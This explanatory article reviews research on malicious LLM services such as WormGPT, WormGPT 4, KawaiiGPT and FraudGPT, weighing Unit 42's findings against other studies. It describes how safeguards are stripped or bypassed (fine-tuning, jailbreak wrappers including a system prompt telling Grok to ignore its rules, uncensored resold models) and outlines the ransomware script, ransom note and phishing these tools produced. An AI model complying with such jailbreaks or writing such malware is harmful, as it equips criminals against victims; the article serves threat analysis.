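# The malicious language models in Unit 42's analysis: WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and similar tools

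## What Unit 42 published and the terms it uses

A malicious large language model is a model or chatbot offered for crime, with its safeguards removed or bypassed so that it answers requests an ordinary chatbot would refuse. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of such tools on November 25, 2025. The team recounted the history of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, and tested two newer tools, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. Press summaries in January 2026 added a fourth name, FraudGPT.

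The original WormGPT was a subscription service that its developer advertised on hacking forums. In 2023, researchers used it to write fluent fraud emails, and the developer closed it the same year. WormGPT 4 is sold by subscription through a website and a channel on the messaging app Telegram. At Unit 42's request, it produced a ransom note and a script that encrypts a victim's files. KawaiiGPT is free on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It gave Unit 42 a phishing email (a deceptive message meant to obtain passwords, money or access), a ransom note and two short programs, one for lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network) and one for exfiltration (copying stolen data out of the victim's network). Sellers advertise FraudGPT on Telegram and the dark web, but Unit 42's article does not include a test of it. When another security team,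 Cisco Talos, tried to buy access, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency, according to the team's *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*.

### Publication and press coverage

The article's English title is *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI: Malicious LLMs*. A Japanese edition, Unit 42's *AIのデュアルユースのジレンマ* (2025), has the same date. Trade outlets covered the article immediately, and some used a more dramatic term for the tools. SecurityWeek's *WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT*, for example, uses "dark LLMs" in its headline, which means the same thing as "malicious LLMs".

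The most useful of the early reports is CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*, because its reporter interviewed Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence. Piazza gave a less alarming account than the rest of the article. He said LLMs may produce malware faster, but internal tests at Palo Alto Networks had found most of the resulting code easy to detect. He worried that a person no longer has to know the term "lateral movement" to get a script for it, and can instead ask how to find other systems on the network.

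The January coverage reported no new tests. ITdaily's *Rise of dark LLMs lowers the barrier to cyberattacks* and VOI's *Palo Alto Networks Reveals the Dangers of Dark LLMs* both summarize the November findings, and both list FraudGPT beside the tools Unit 42 examined. The coverage is less precise than the original analysis and gives a stronger impression than the tests support. VOI describes all the named models as openly traded on Telegram and dark web forums, although KawaiiGPT is free. ITdaily describes "flawless" phishing texts and a fully fledged underground market, while Unit 42's captions call the ransomware script and the lateral movement script "rudimentary".

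According to CyberScoop, by late summer 2026 Unit 42's main concerns had shifted to agentic models, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and to the most capable models, which their developers still made available only to defenders.

### Models and safeguards

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose or code in response to a request. It works by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its parameters, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone with the parameters and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

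Some companies keep a model's parameters private, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, and let customers use the model only through a website or an API, a paid connection through which a program sends requests to a model that another company runs. Other companies publish the parameters, as Meta did with several of its Llama models. Anyone can download, run and alter these models, which are called open-weight models.

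Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, usually refuses to write a phishing email. Cisco Talos divides safeguards into alignment and guardrails. Alignment is training that steers the model's answers toward human values, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of its parameters. Guardrails are additional checks that run while someone is using the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model is no longer subject to the company's guardrails and can freely retrain the model to undo its alignment. An API customer uses the model through the company's own systems, where the company can keep its guardrails in place. Criminal services that rely on an API typically use prompts designed to get around the model's refusals.

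### Three ways a service can come to lack safeguards

**Fine-tuning an open-weight model** means training it further on chosen examples. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of examples that weaken safeguards, harmful material and ordinary datasets with every refusal deleted. The developer of the original WormGPT claimed to have used the first kind, training a free model on a private collection of malware-related data.

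**Jailbreaking a mainstream model through a wrapper.** A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should refuse, without changing the model. A wrapper is a program or website that passes requests to someone else's model and presents the answers as its own. A service can combine the two by adding a hidden jailbreak to each customer's question and sending both to a well-known company's model. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a case from February 2025, a tool on a criminal forum that researchers judged to be a wrapper on Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The tool's system prompt, the standing instructions it added to each request, told Grok to ignore its own rules.

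**Reselling an uncensored model.** An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has already altered so that it seldom refuses. A seller can download one, put it behind a chat page and charge for access without training anything. Lin and colleagues identified more than 11,000 such models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models.

The three look the same to customers, a chat box that does not refuse, but their costs are quite different. Fine-tuning requires suitable data and computing time, although newer techniques that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters have made it much cheaper. A wrapper needs almost no capital, only an account with the model's owner and a working jailbreak. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services and projects from 2023 and found that most simply prompted an existing model, the cheapest option.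 A reseller avoids training costs but must still pay for machines to run the model, and Cisco Talos points out that larger models, which generally give better results, need more of them.

Quality depends mostly on the underlying model. A wrapper can be as capable as the commercial model it uses, but only while the jailbreak works, which may not be long. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They found that after late 2024 users complained of jailbreaks that worked for a week or only a few days. Some turned to models they could run offline, where a known jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these models were slower and generally gave much poorer answers.

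The same trade-off determines who can shut a service down. The company behind a wrapped model can close the account or block the jailbreak, and the product stops working that day. But the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues found malicious services on Poe, a public platform for hosting chatbots, that stayed up throughout about eight months of observation despite breaking Poe's rules. A fine-tuned or uncensored model has no such company behind it. Police or a web host can take down the seller's site, and Hugging Face can delete a model from its library, but neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded.

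### Unit 42's definition and claims

Unit 42 defines malicious LLMs as models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes". It says they differ from mainstream models because their makers deliberately removed ethical constraints and safety filters during the original training or fine-tuning. The definition also includes the features sellers advertise, which are writing phishing emails, producing polymorphic malware (malicious software that changes its own code to avoid recognition) and automating reconnaissance (scouting a target before an attack). Unit 42's published tests cover only one of these three features, phishing.

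Read strictly, the definition covers fine-tuned and uncensored models but excludes wrappers, which use an unaltered model. Unit 42 could not establish which kind of tool it was examining. The developers of WormGPT 4 neither confirm nor deny that they rely on jailbreaks. KawaiiGPT's creator presents it as a custom-built model, a claim Unit 42 repeats with the words "whether true or not", while CyberScoop describes it as probably a copy of an open-source or older commercial model. The article introduces both tools as "purpose-built models", but its evidence does not establish that they are. The broader sense of the term, which covers any model or chatbot offered for crime with its safeguards removed or bypassed, applies whether or not the underlying model was altered.

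The "dual-use dilemma" in the title is that the same knowledge makes a technology both valuable and dangerous. People usually apply the term to nuclear physics or biotechnology. Unit 42 attributes the dilemma in LLMs to two of their strengths.

- **Fluent language.** A model writes text that is grammatical, fits its context and can manipulate the reader. This helps with phishing, its telephone equivalent, and business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which the sender poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.
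- **Fluent code.** A model writes, repairs and modifies working programs quickly, and a malicious script is, technically, just another program.

In the CyberScoop interview, Piazza compared these models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security professionals built for testing defenses and that criminals also use. The comparison is especially apt because a model's writing and programming abilities come from its general training. Removing the safeguards does not by itself improve those abilities and only makes them available for more purposes.

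Unit 42 argues that these strengths affect crime in two ways. The first, under the heading "scale over skill", is that people with little expertise can now run large campaigns of better quality than before. The second, under "time compression", is that researching a target, writing a personalized lure and preparing basic code now take minutes of typing instead of hours or days.

The second claim is hard to accept for a whole attack, because the attacker must still find a way in, get the code to run on a real network and collect the money, even if a model can draft an email or a short script in moments. The claim about skill is more contentious. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence on the forums that novices were successfully using these tools to learn or to build anything that worked, and users often reported that the code was unusable without expert correction. Forum posts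 are imperfect evidence too, because people who profit from a method have reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers considered this but argued that sellers would have a strong incentive to advertise a method that turned beginners into capable attackers.

### How Unit 42 reached its findings

Unit 42's researchers typed requests into WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT and published screenshots of the answers. They installed KawaiiGPT on Linux computers, which often took less than five minutes. They got prices, user numbers and the sellers' promises from web pages, forum advertisements and Telegram channels.

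Unit 42's article is good evidence that the tools exist, that they were on offer in the fall of 2025 and that they answered requests that mainstream chatbots normally refuse. It is weaker evidence of how useful the answers were. Unit 42 calls the scripts functional but does not describe testing them against a defended machine or report how often requests failed. The team also did not put the same requests to an ordinary chatbot or compare the results with the ready-made scripts that already circulate among criminals, so the article cannot show how much the tools add. It also contains no technical examination of the systems underlying the tools. Lin and colleagues had attempted that kind of examination two years earlier, by reading source code where sellers supplied it and by monitoring the network traffic of services that ran on websites.

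Unit 42 traced no victims either, yet its article concludes that the analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs". The article supports this with the size of the tools' Telegram channels and KawaiiGPT's self-reported user numbers. Those figures show interest in the tools, but they include people who were only curious and cannot link any tool to an attack.

Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial stake in the subject because it sells security products. The article advertises the company's AI security assessment and incident response service near the top and again at the end. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. Those incentives are a reason to discount the article's more sweeping language, but they give readers little reason to doubt the screenshots.

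The company has also published less alarming material. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI, from programs that call on a model while running to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had turned up on computers that the company's software protects. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. These figures cover AI-related malware in general and reveal little about the tools in the 2025 article, because the computer records end in June 2025. Unit 42 dates the first sighting of KawaiiGPT to July of that year and the start of WormGPT 4's sales campaign to late September.

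## WormGPT and FraudGPT, the tools of 2023

The original WormGPT was on sale for about six weeks in the summer of 2023, two years before Unit 42 tested the product that now uses its name. Sources give different launch dates because the developer announced the project before selling it. According to *Hype vs. Reality*, a 2023 report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, the developer announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, and opened it to buyers in June. Abnormal Security's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (2024) dates the launch to June 28. Unit 42 says July, the month in which the first outside test appeared. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025, gives the launch date as March 2023, which matches the announcement but not the start of sales.

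### What WormGPT's developer claimed

The developer used the name Last on the forum. Krebs on Security (2023), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, traced the account to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who agreed to an interview. He had sold malware on the forum before, including a program that steals data and records keystrokes.

His first advertisement offered an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It promised fast answers of unlimited length, privacy, a choice of several models and memory of the conversation. Access cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000, according to Sancho and Ciancaglini.

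The developer insisted that WormGPT was a custom system and not a jailbreak prompt for ChatGPT. He told Krebs on Security that since its launch it had run on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021 with about six billion parameters. Extra training data supposedly set WormGPT apart. Unit 42 says this data allegedly included malware code, write-ups of software exploits and phishing templates, but the developer kept the datasets secret, so his word is the only evidence for the claim.

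The tool probably lacked ethical guardrails because GPT-J, the model it was built on, had few to begin with. GPT-J continues whatever text it receives, and its makers had not trained it to refuse requests. Unit 42 says instead that the training on malware ensured the lack of guardrails. That training might have improved the tool's answers about malware, but the tool would have answered without it.

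The developer made modest claims about WormGPT when he was not selling it. He told Krebs on Security that it was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that its dataset was big.

### The published test of WormGPT

SlashNext, an email security company, got access to WormGPT through a forum in July 2023. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of the company's report, describes a single experiment in which the tester asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. The report called the resulting email "remarkably persuasive" and warned that the tool was a significant threat even in the hands of novices.

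The experiment is decent evidence that a working chatbot existed and would write a fraud email on request. SlashNext did not report testing the email on readers or comparing it with one from ChatGPT or a human fraudster, so the experiment is poor evidence that the email was unusually good. The same report describes a forum post in which a criminal recommended drafting a message in one's own language, translating it and having ChatGPT polish it, so criminals could already produce fluent fraud emails without WormGPT.

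SlashNext published no test of malware. Unit 42 still lists help with malware among the abilities that researchers had demonstrated, although it describes this ability only as something the seller advertised. In late July, the seller told a forum user that a malware script from WormGPT would almost certainly escape most antivirus programs. Support for such claims came from the sales thread, where users praised the tool, according to Abnormal Security.

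Later researchers have mostly accepted that WormGPT was a real custom model. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 follow-up to the Trend Micro report, calls it the only offering that looked like a genuine LLM trained on malicious data, and Abnormal Security calls it the only real one built for cybercriminals. They may be right, since GPT-J was free and a small team could have fine-tuned it. But neither describes examining the model, and SlashNext did not explain how it knew that WormGPT was built on GPT-J.

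### Publicity, closure and income

More than 100 news sites covered WormGPT, by Abnormal Security's count, and the developer began to play down its criminal uses. At the end of July he protested on his Telegram channel that the service was "uncensored, not blackhat" (a blackhat is a criminal hacker). He told Krebs on Security that he had blocked several subjects, including murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime, and was working on blocking BEC. Meanwhile, he was still promising undetectable malware to customers on Exploit, a more serious criminal forum.

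Sales of WormGPT stopped on August 8, 2023. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums from late 2023, reproduces the closing message, in which the developer blamed media attention. He also wrote that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. Some users regretted the closure, while others, on Hack Forums and the Russian-language forum XSS, said the whole project had been a scam.

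The developer said WormGPT had roughly 200 paying customers. In a 2024 study of malicious services, Lin and colleagues tried to measure its income directly. They found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used for payments and counted 84 incoming transactions between July 20 and September 12, 2023, which they calculated were worth $28,325.

That figure may be unreliable, because the study also gives the amounts in coins, about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, which were worth only about $11,000 together at that summer's prices. The payments also continued for five weeks after the announced closure. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access, and they found other buyers on the forums with the same complaint, so some of the income probably came from people who got nothing.

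### FraudGPT

FraudGPT appeared on Telegram on July 22, 2023, while WormGPT was still on sale. An early report by the security company Netenrich relied on the seller's promotional material. The seller, who used the name CanadianKingpin12, presented FraudGPT as a successor to WormGPT. Forums repeatedly deleted the sales threads for breaking their rules, according to Abnormal Security, and the seller came to depend on Telegram.

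FraudGPT's price varied with the place and the date. Netenrich reported $200 a month and up to $1,700 a year. Sancho and Ciancaglini found it for $90 a month on a Telegram channel whose administrator claimed to be only a reseller, and Lin and colleagues recorded €90. Trustwave, another security company, gives ranges of $90 to $200 a month and $800 to $1,700 a year.

The advertised tasks covered most of the work of online fraud. The website that Cisco Talos examined advertised help with writing phishing emails, text messages and scam pages, finding online shops where stolen cards would work, and checking whether card details were valid. It also advertised malicious code, vulnerability scans and hosting for ten pages a month. A language model cannot host a web page or check a card by itself, so if the advertisement was accurate, customers were buying ordinary fraud services along with a chatbot.

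There is little reason to think the FraudGPT offer was honest. Talos tried to buy access and failed, and it found several people whom the same seller had cheated. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and received nothing. Sancho and Ciancaglini looked for proof that the product worked and found only advertisements and the seller's demonstration videos.

Sancho and Ciancaglini also had doubts because, by July 27, 2023, the Telegram channel was offering FraudGPT together with three other chatbots, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. WormGPT had taken a team months to build, and four custom models at once would have taken far more labor and computing. The researchers guessed that all four were wrappers around a jailbroken ChatGPT or Google's Bard, reached through stolen accounts. By August, all the offers were gone from the channel.

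Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly reports that the FraudGPT now on sale has moved away from standalone models and toward basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones. The security company explains that most customers want help with routine fraud, such as copying a login page, collecting information about targets or writing a scam script, rather than with engineering complex malware, and that an ordinary commercial model does this well. Ciancaglini and Sancho add that jailbreaking a commercial model saves money, since the criminal benefits from billions of dollars of other people's research.

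The argument is sensible, but Rapid7 publishes no technical evidence about FraudGPT itself, such as network traffic or source code. Its account also implies that FraudGPT once ran on its own model, which nobody has shown. Rapid7 describes the tool as a staple of the criminal economy, while Talos concluded in 2025 that the seller had no working product. Both could be true if other sellers have taken over the name.

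### The Malla study

The most careful evidence about the tools of 2023 comes from a study by Lin and colleagues, which first appeared in January 2024. They abbreviate "malicious LLM application" to "Malla". The study is now a historical record, because the models it tested are several generations old and most of the services no longer exist.

The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, posted between November 30, 2022, and October 12, 2023. They searched with 145 keywords, used GPT-4 to filter the results and checked the remaining listings by hand. This left 25 listings for 14 services. The earliest, for a product named CodeGPT, dates from April 12, 2023, so WormGPT was not the first of its kind on sale. Most of the growth came in July and August, when the number of listings rose from two to 12.

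The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by purchase. The other five were WormGPT, FraudGPT, BLACKHATGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. The team paid for the first three but never got access, and the seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal. The team therefore couldn't test WormGPT or FraudGPT, and the study's information about their abilities and prices (€109 and €90 a month) comes from advertisements.

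The services WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which showed that they sent requests to Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older models that OpenAI offered through its API. Network traffic and a hosting page showed that BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

For three more services, the researchers had to infer the model from its writing. They put the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 answers and trained a classifier to recognize which model had written each one. In testing, about 87 percent of its attributions to a model were correct (precision), and it caught about 87 percent of each model's answers (recall). The classifier could choose only among the six candidates, but its choices agreed with what the sellers said and with clues in the traffic. The last two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were only jailbreak prompts.

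None of the nine was a model that criminals had built. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT depended on OpenAI and stopped working when the company retired the two Davinci models on January 4, 2024. By March 2024 only four of the nine were still available.

**Scoring the answers.** The researchers collected 1,107 pairs of prompts and responses from the nine services. For the quality scores they used 31 prompts, each asked three times. An answer had to pass every check to count as a success:

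- **Code** had to be in the right format, compile without errors and pass VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus scanners on a file.
- **Phishing emails** had to score as easy to read on a standard readability index and get past a commercial spam filter.
- **Scam sites** had to work in a web browser and pass VirusTotal.

The table gives the share of answers that passed all the checks.

| Service | Price | Underlying model | Code | Phishing emails | Scam sites |
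|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not given (jailbreak prompt) | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% | 13% | 0% |
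| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not given (jailbreak prompt) | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price did not predict quality. BadGPT had the most expensive monthly subscription of the nine and did badly at everything, while Evil-GPT cost a one-time $10 and wrote usable code about half the time. WolfGPT succeeded with emails because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words that spam filters look for.

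The scores are rough. There were only five prompts for emails and five for scam sites, so EscapeGPT's perfect result for sites is based on about 15 answers. The prompts also came from the sellers' own advertisements, and the sellers presumably chose requests that their products handled well. Code can also compile and pass a virus scan without doing any harm. Two security professionals read 30 of the successful code samples and found that four were harmless.

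The tools did worse in two further experiments that came closer to real use. In the first, the researchers asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-center system. They got 50 programs, 22 of which compiled, and ran those 22 against a vulnerable copy of the system. None succeeded. Many only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it, without attempting an attack. Some of the generated attacks did work on a training site that is vulnerable by design, so the services could produce textbook examples but could not adapt them to a particular target.

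In the second experiment, 83 American adults judged a mix of emails and websites. They correctly identified 78 percent of the phishing emails from the malicious services, but only 69 percent of those that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. Most of the machine-written emails urgently demanded personal details or a transfer, which made people suspicious. The older ones more often invited the reader to open an attachment or get in touch.

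This result casts some doubt on SlashNext's alarm about WormGPT's invoice email, which used the same kind of pressure. It does not refute SlashNext's concern, because the experiment did not include WormGPT, and participants did not see the sender addresses or web addresses that people normally use to spot a fake. But the experiment is the better test of the two, because it showed readers the emails and included a comparison.

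The researchers also compared the tools' output with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages that people had reported since November 2022, and found no close matches. With so few emails, this result is weak evidence of how often criminals used the tools.

### How WormGPT became a generic name

After the developer shut WormGPT down, nobody was left to challenge others who used its well-known name. Buyers could not check a new product against the original, and researchers had much the same problem. Trustwave found screenshots of a "WormGPT v2" but had no copy of WormGPT to compare them with, so it could not rule out a fake.

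By mid-2024 criminal shops were selling an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3, without saying how they differed. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Surging Hype*, could not establish whether any of these continued the old project. Other sellers chose similar names, such as EscapeGPT and EvilGPT, and customers soon grew suspicious. Abnormal Security describes tools that refused criminal requests, saying they could not perform illegal activities, which strongly suggests that they ran on ChatGPT with its safeguards still working.

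The name WormGPT has since become a common noun. CyberScoop uses "WormGPTs" for uncensored tools that sellers usually assemble from open-source models and other parts. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes two products with the name that ran on models from xAI and Mistral. Rapid7 calls WormGPT a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and counts WormGPT 4 among the copycats.

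Rapid7 also states that the modern variants share no code with the original. This is probably true, but the company does not say how it compared them, and the original code was never public. Ciancaglini and Sancho more cautiously call the chance of any connection "vanishingly small". They found several Telegram channels using the name, and chatbots on FlowGPT, a site where anyone can set up a customized chatbot.

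Ciancaglini and Sancho's most striking example is a website that uses a shortened form of the WormGPT name and seeks investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". Its operators claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, an average of over $20,000 each. The claimed total is about a hundred times the income that Lin and colleagues attributed to WormGPT in 2023. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the claim and were still investigating it when they published their report.

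## WormGPT 4, sold by subscription

WormGPT 4 is a chatbot sold by subscription or for a single payment, under the name of a service that had closed two years earlier. According to Unit 42, the sales campaign began around September 27, 2025, with advertisements on Telegram and on underground forums such as DarknetArmy. The product is named WormGPT on its website and WormGPT 4 on its Telegram channel. Unit 42 uses the longer name to distinguish it from other products that use the brand.

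### The website and the Telegram channel

The website looks much like an ordinary software company's. Its home page has buttons for starting a free trial and joining the community, and a separate page lists four plans. The sellers mainly promise a model with no ethical limits, which they call "an AI without boundaries".

The Telegram channel is used for both sales and support. Unit 42's screenshot shows 571 subscribers, several messages with reactions and a pinned notice about server maintenance. Unit 42 takes the subscriber count as evidence of "a dedicated and active user base".

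The Telegram channel's 571 subscribers are weak evidence of how many people paid for WormGPT 4. Anyone can join the channel for free, so the count may include security researchers, journalists and rival sellers, and channel owners can also buy fake subscribers. Some customers may never have joined, since they could pay through the website. The number of paying users could therefore be far below 571 or, less probably, above it. In July 2023, DataBreaches.Net carried a report that the original WormGPT's channel had gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week, while its developer claimed only about 200 paying customers.

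Payments would be a better measure. Lin and colleagues traced some payments to the original WormGPT through its cryptocurrency addresses, but Unit 42 did not report any for WormGPT 4.

### Prices and the permanent license

Unit 42's screenshot of the website shows these prices:

| Plan | Price | Average cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $50 | $50.00 |
| Three months | $110 | $36.67 |
| One year | $175 | $14.58 |
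| Permanent | $220 | $18.33 over one year, $9.17 over two |

The discounts for longer plans are steep. The annual plan costs less than four monthly payments, which total $200. Permanent access costs only $45 more than the annual plan and less than five monthly payments.

The sellers also offer the full source code. SecurityWeek reports that the $220 plan includes it, while CyberScoop describes it as an optional purchase. In 2023 the developer of the original WormGPT asked for €5,000 for a private installation, a much higher price, though it may also have covered setup work.

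Nobody outside the business knows its costs, so any explanation of these prices is inference. The plans advertise unlimited use, but every answer uses computing time that someone has to pay for, so a customer who pays $220 once and sends requests for years could cost the seller more than that. The offer makes sense if each answer costs the seller almost nothing, perhaps because the model is small or because somebody else is paying. Rapid7 describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and API keys, which let criminals run up computing bills in a victim's name.

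The offer also makes sense if the seller expects most customers to lose interest within weeks, or doubts that the service will last. A blocked jailbreak, a takedown or bad publicity could end it at any time, and selling permanent licenses lets the seller collect the money first. Legitimate software companies also sell lifetime licenses, often to raise cash early, so a low price alone is not a sign of fraud.

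The source code offer is a better clue. Sellers who had spent heavily on training their own model would risk a lot by selling the complete product for $220, because any buyer could open a competing service. They would risk much less if the code were mainly a chat page and a connection to someone else's model. The offer is therefore weak evidence that the product was cheap to build. It is also only an advertisement, and "full source code" might not include a model.

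Competitors have since charged even less. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys"; Antipov, 2026) reports that a service called MessiahGPT costs $8 a month. Its sellers promise much the same things as WormGPT 4's. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found them marketing it as an uncensored service for all three. Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* describes another uncensored service on the underground market, Luciferus. Customers who see nearly identical promises and cannot easily compare quality are likely to choose by price, which may partly explain the low prices.

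### The encryption script

Unit 42 published two outputs from WormGPT 4, a script and a ransom note. The researchers got the script by asking for a program that would encrypt and lock every PDF file on a Windows computer. The chatbot immediately returned one in PowerShell, the scripting language that comes with Windows.

The user can set which type of file the script looks for and where it searches. By default it searches the whole C: drive, normally a computer's main disk. It encrypts files with AES-256, a standard method also used to protect laptops and private messages. An optional component sends stolen data out through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The text around the script is melodramatic and describes the program as "silent, fast, and brutal".

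Unit 42 considers the Tor component a sign that the tool is meant for "semi-professional, profit-driven cyber operations". That is a lot to infer from one feature. Ransomware groups commonly steal data before encrypting it, and security companies have publicly described the practice for years, so a general-purpose model could add such a component without special design. The customer would also have to set up a server to receive the stolen data. Unit 42 does not say whether the researchers tried a transfer.

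The request was limited to one type of file on one operating system, and to the part of ransomware that most resembles ordinary programming. Backup programs and file-protection tools also search a disk for certain files and encrypt them. The script is ransomware because it runs without the owner's permission and someone else holds the key.

### The ransom note

The second output was a ransom note. It claims that "military-grade encryption" has locked the files and gives the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubles. Unit 42 says the notes WormGPT 4 writes are designed to maximize fear and compliance.

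The ransom note is good evidence that the chatbot will write threats, but not that it has any special ability, because a deadline and a rising price are familiar tactics that a criminal could copy from an earlier note. "Military-grade" is mostly a marketing phrase, since AES-256 is available to everyone. Good writing also matters less in a ransom note than in a phishing email, which has to persuade a reader who can ignore it. The reader of a ransom note has already lost access to the files.

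### Claims about phishing and business email compromise

Unit 42 makes some of its strongest claims about WormGPT 4's ability to write deceptive messages, which Unit 42 did not demonstrate. It says the tool can persuasively imitate a chief executive or a trusted supplier in a message, and that this lets unskilled attackers run campaigns "far more likely to bypass both automated email filters and human scrutiny". In its product summary, Unit 42 also credits WormGPT 4 with "credible linguistic manipulation" for phishing and business email compromise (BEC).

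The article shows no phishing or BEC message from WormGPT 4. The one phishing email it reproduces came from KawaiiGPT, and the persuasive fraud emails in its historical section came from the 2023 WormGPT. Unit 42 also reports no tests with email filters or human readers. SecurityWeek nevertheless repeats the claim as fact.

The basic claim is still plausible. Most current language models write fluent business English, and a chatbot that will write a ransom note is unlikely to refuse to write a fake invoice. The claim about filters and readers is harder to accept, because fluent text does not guarantee that an email arrives or that anyone trusts it. Most of the phishing emails that Lin and colleagues collected from earlier services failed the researchers' readability and spam checks. Mail systems also check the sender's address, the links and the server's reputation, none of which a chatbot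 controls.

### A purchase by SOCRadar

SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, got less impressive results from a product with the same name. *WormGPT: The Blueprint for Malicious AI* (April 2026), its history of the brand, describes buying access through a public website that uses the WormGPT name. SOCRadar does not say which site, so it is unclear whether this was the product Unit 42 tested.

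The purchase began with an automated exchange on Telegram. A human operator with limited English then supplied a code for a cryptocurrency payment, and the buyer received access through a Telegram bot within about an hour. Prices depended on the version. Version v3 had fewer options and did not accept uploaded files.

SOCRadar made four requests:

- **Malware of any kind.** The bot chose to write a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. SOCRadar says the script was easy to find on the web.
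- **A keylogger for a specific system.** The bot produced a version in Python for Apple's macOS.
- **A phishing page.** The bot wrote a copy of Google's sign-in page that collects passwords. Telegram could not display the page, so the customer received only the code.
- **Ransomware.** The bot wrote a program to encrypt the files on a Windows desktop. To the question of whether it worked, SOCRadar answered "Hardly", though it called the program a decent attempt and a possible starting point.

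SOCRadar described the experience as "mediocre at best". It still thought the tool had some potential for harm, because a person with no technical knowledge could pay to get all of this without any vetting. The trial was small, and SOCRadar gives few details of how it judged the ransomware. But the trial is a useful addition to Unit 42's article because SOCRadar comments directly on whether the generated ransomware worked.

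### From a script to a ransomware operation

Encrypting files is one step in a ransomware attack, and several others are harder to automate with a single request.

To run the script on a victim's computer, an attacker first needs a way in, usually a stolen password, a flaw in a device that faces the internet or an employee who opens a malicious file. Citing research by the security company Check Point, Krebs (2026) reports in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* that The Gentlemen, one of the most active ransomware groups of 2026, enters through firewalls and VPNs (gateways that let staff connect from outside).

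The attacker then has to spread to other computers. Unit 42's script searches only one drive on one computer by default. A business that loses the PDF files on one laptop can probably carry on and restore them from a backup. Ransomware groups therefore look for administrators' accounts, central servers and backups, so that the victim cannot recover without paying. Check Point found that The Gentlemen encrypts entire networks within hours of getting in.

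All of this has to happen before anyone notices, and security software commonly watches for programs that rewrite thousands of files in quick succession. In the internal tests Piazza described, Palo Alto Networks found most LLM-written malware easy to detect. The company sells software it could have tested the WormGPT 4 script against, but Unit 42's article does not report a result.

Managing the encryption keys is less visible but just as important. AES uses the same key to lock and unlock a file, so if the key remains on the victim's computer, a technician may find it and recover everything for free. If the attacker loses the key, even a victim who pays gets nothing back, and later victims have less reason to pay. A group with many victims also needs a different key for each, or the first one to pay could share the key with the rest.

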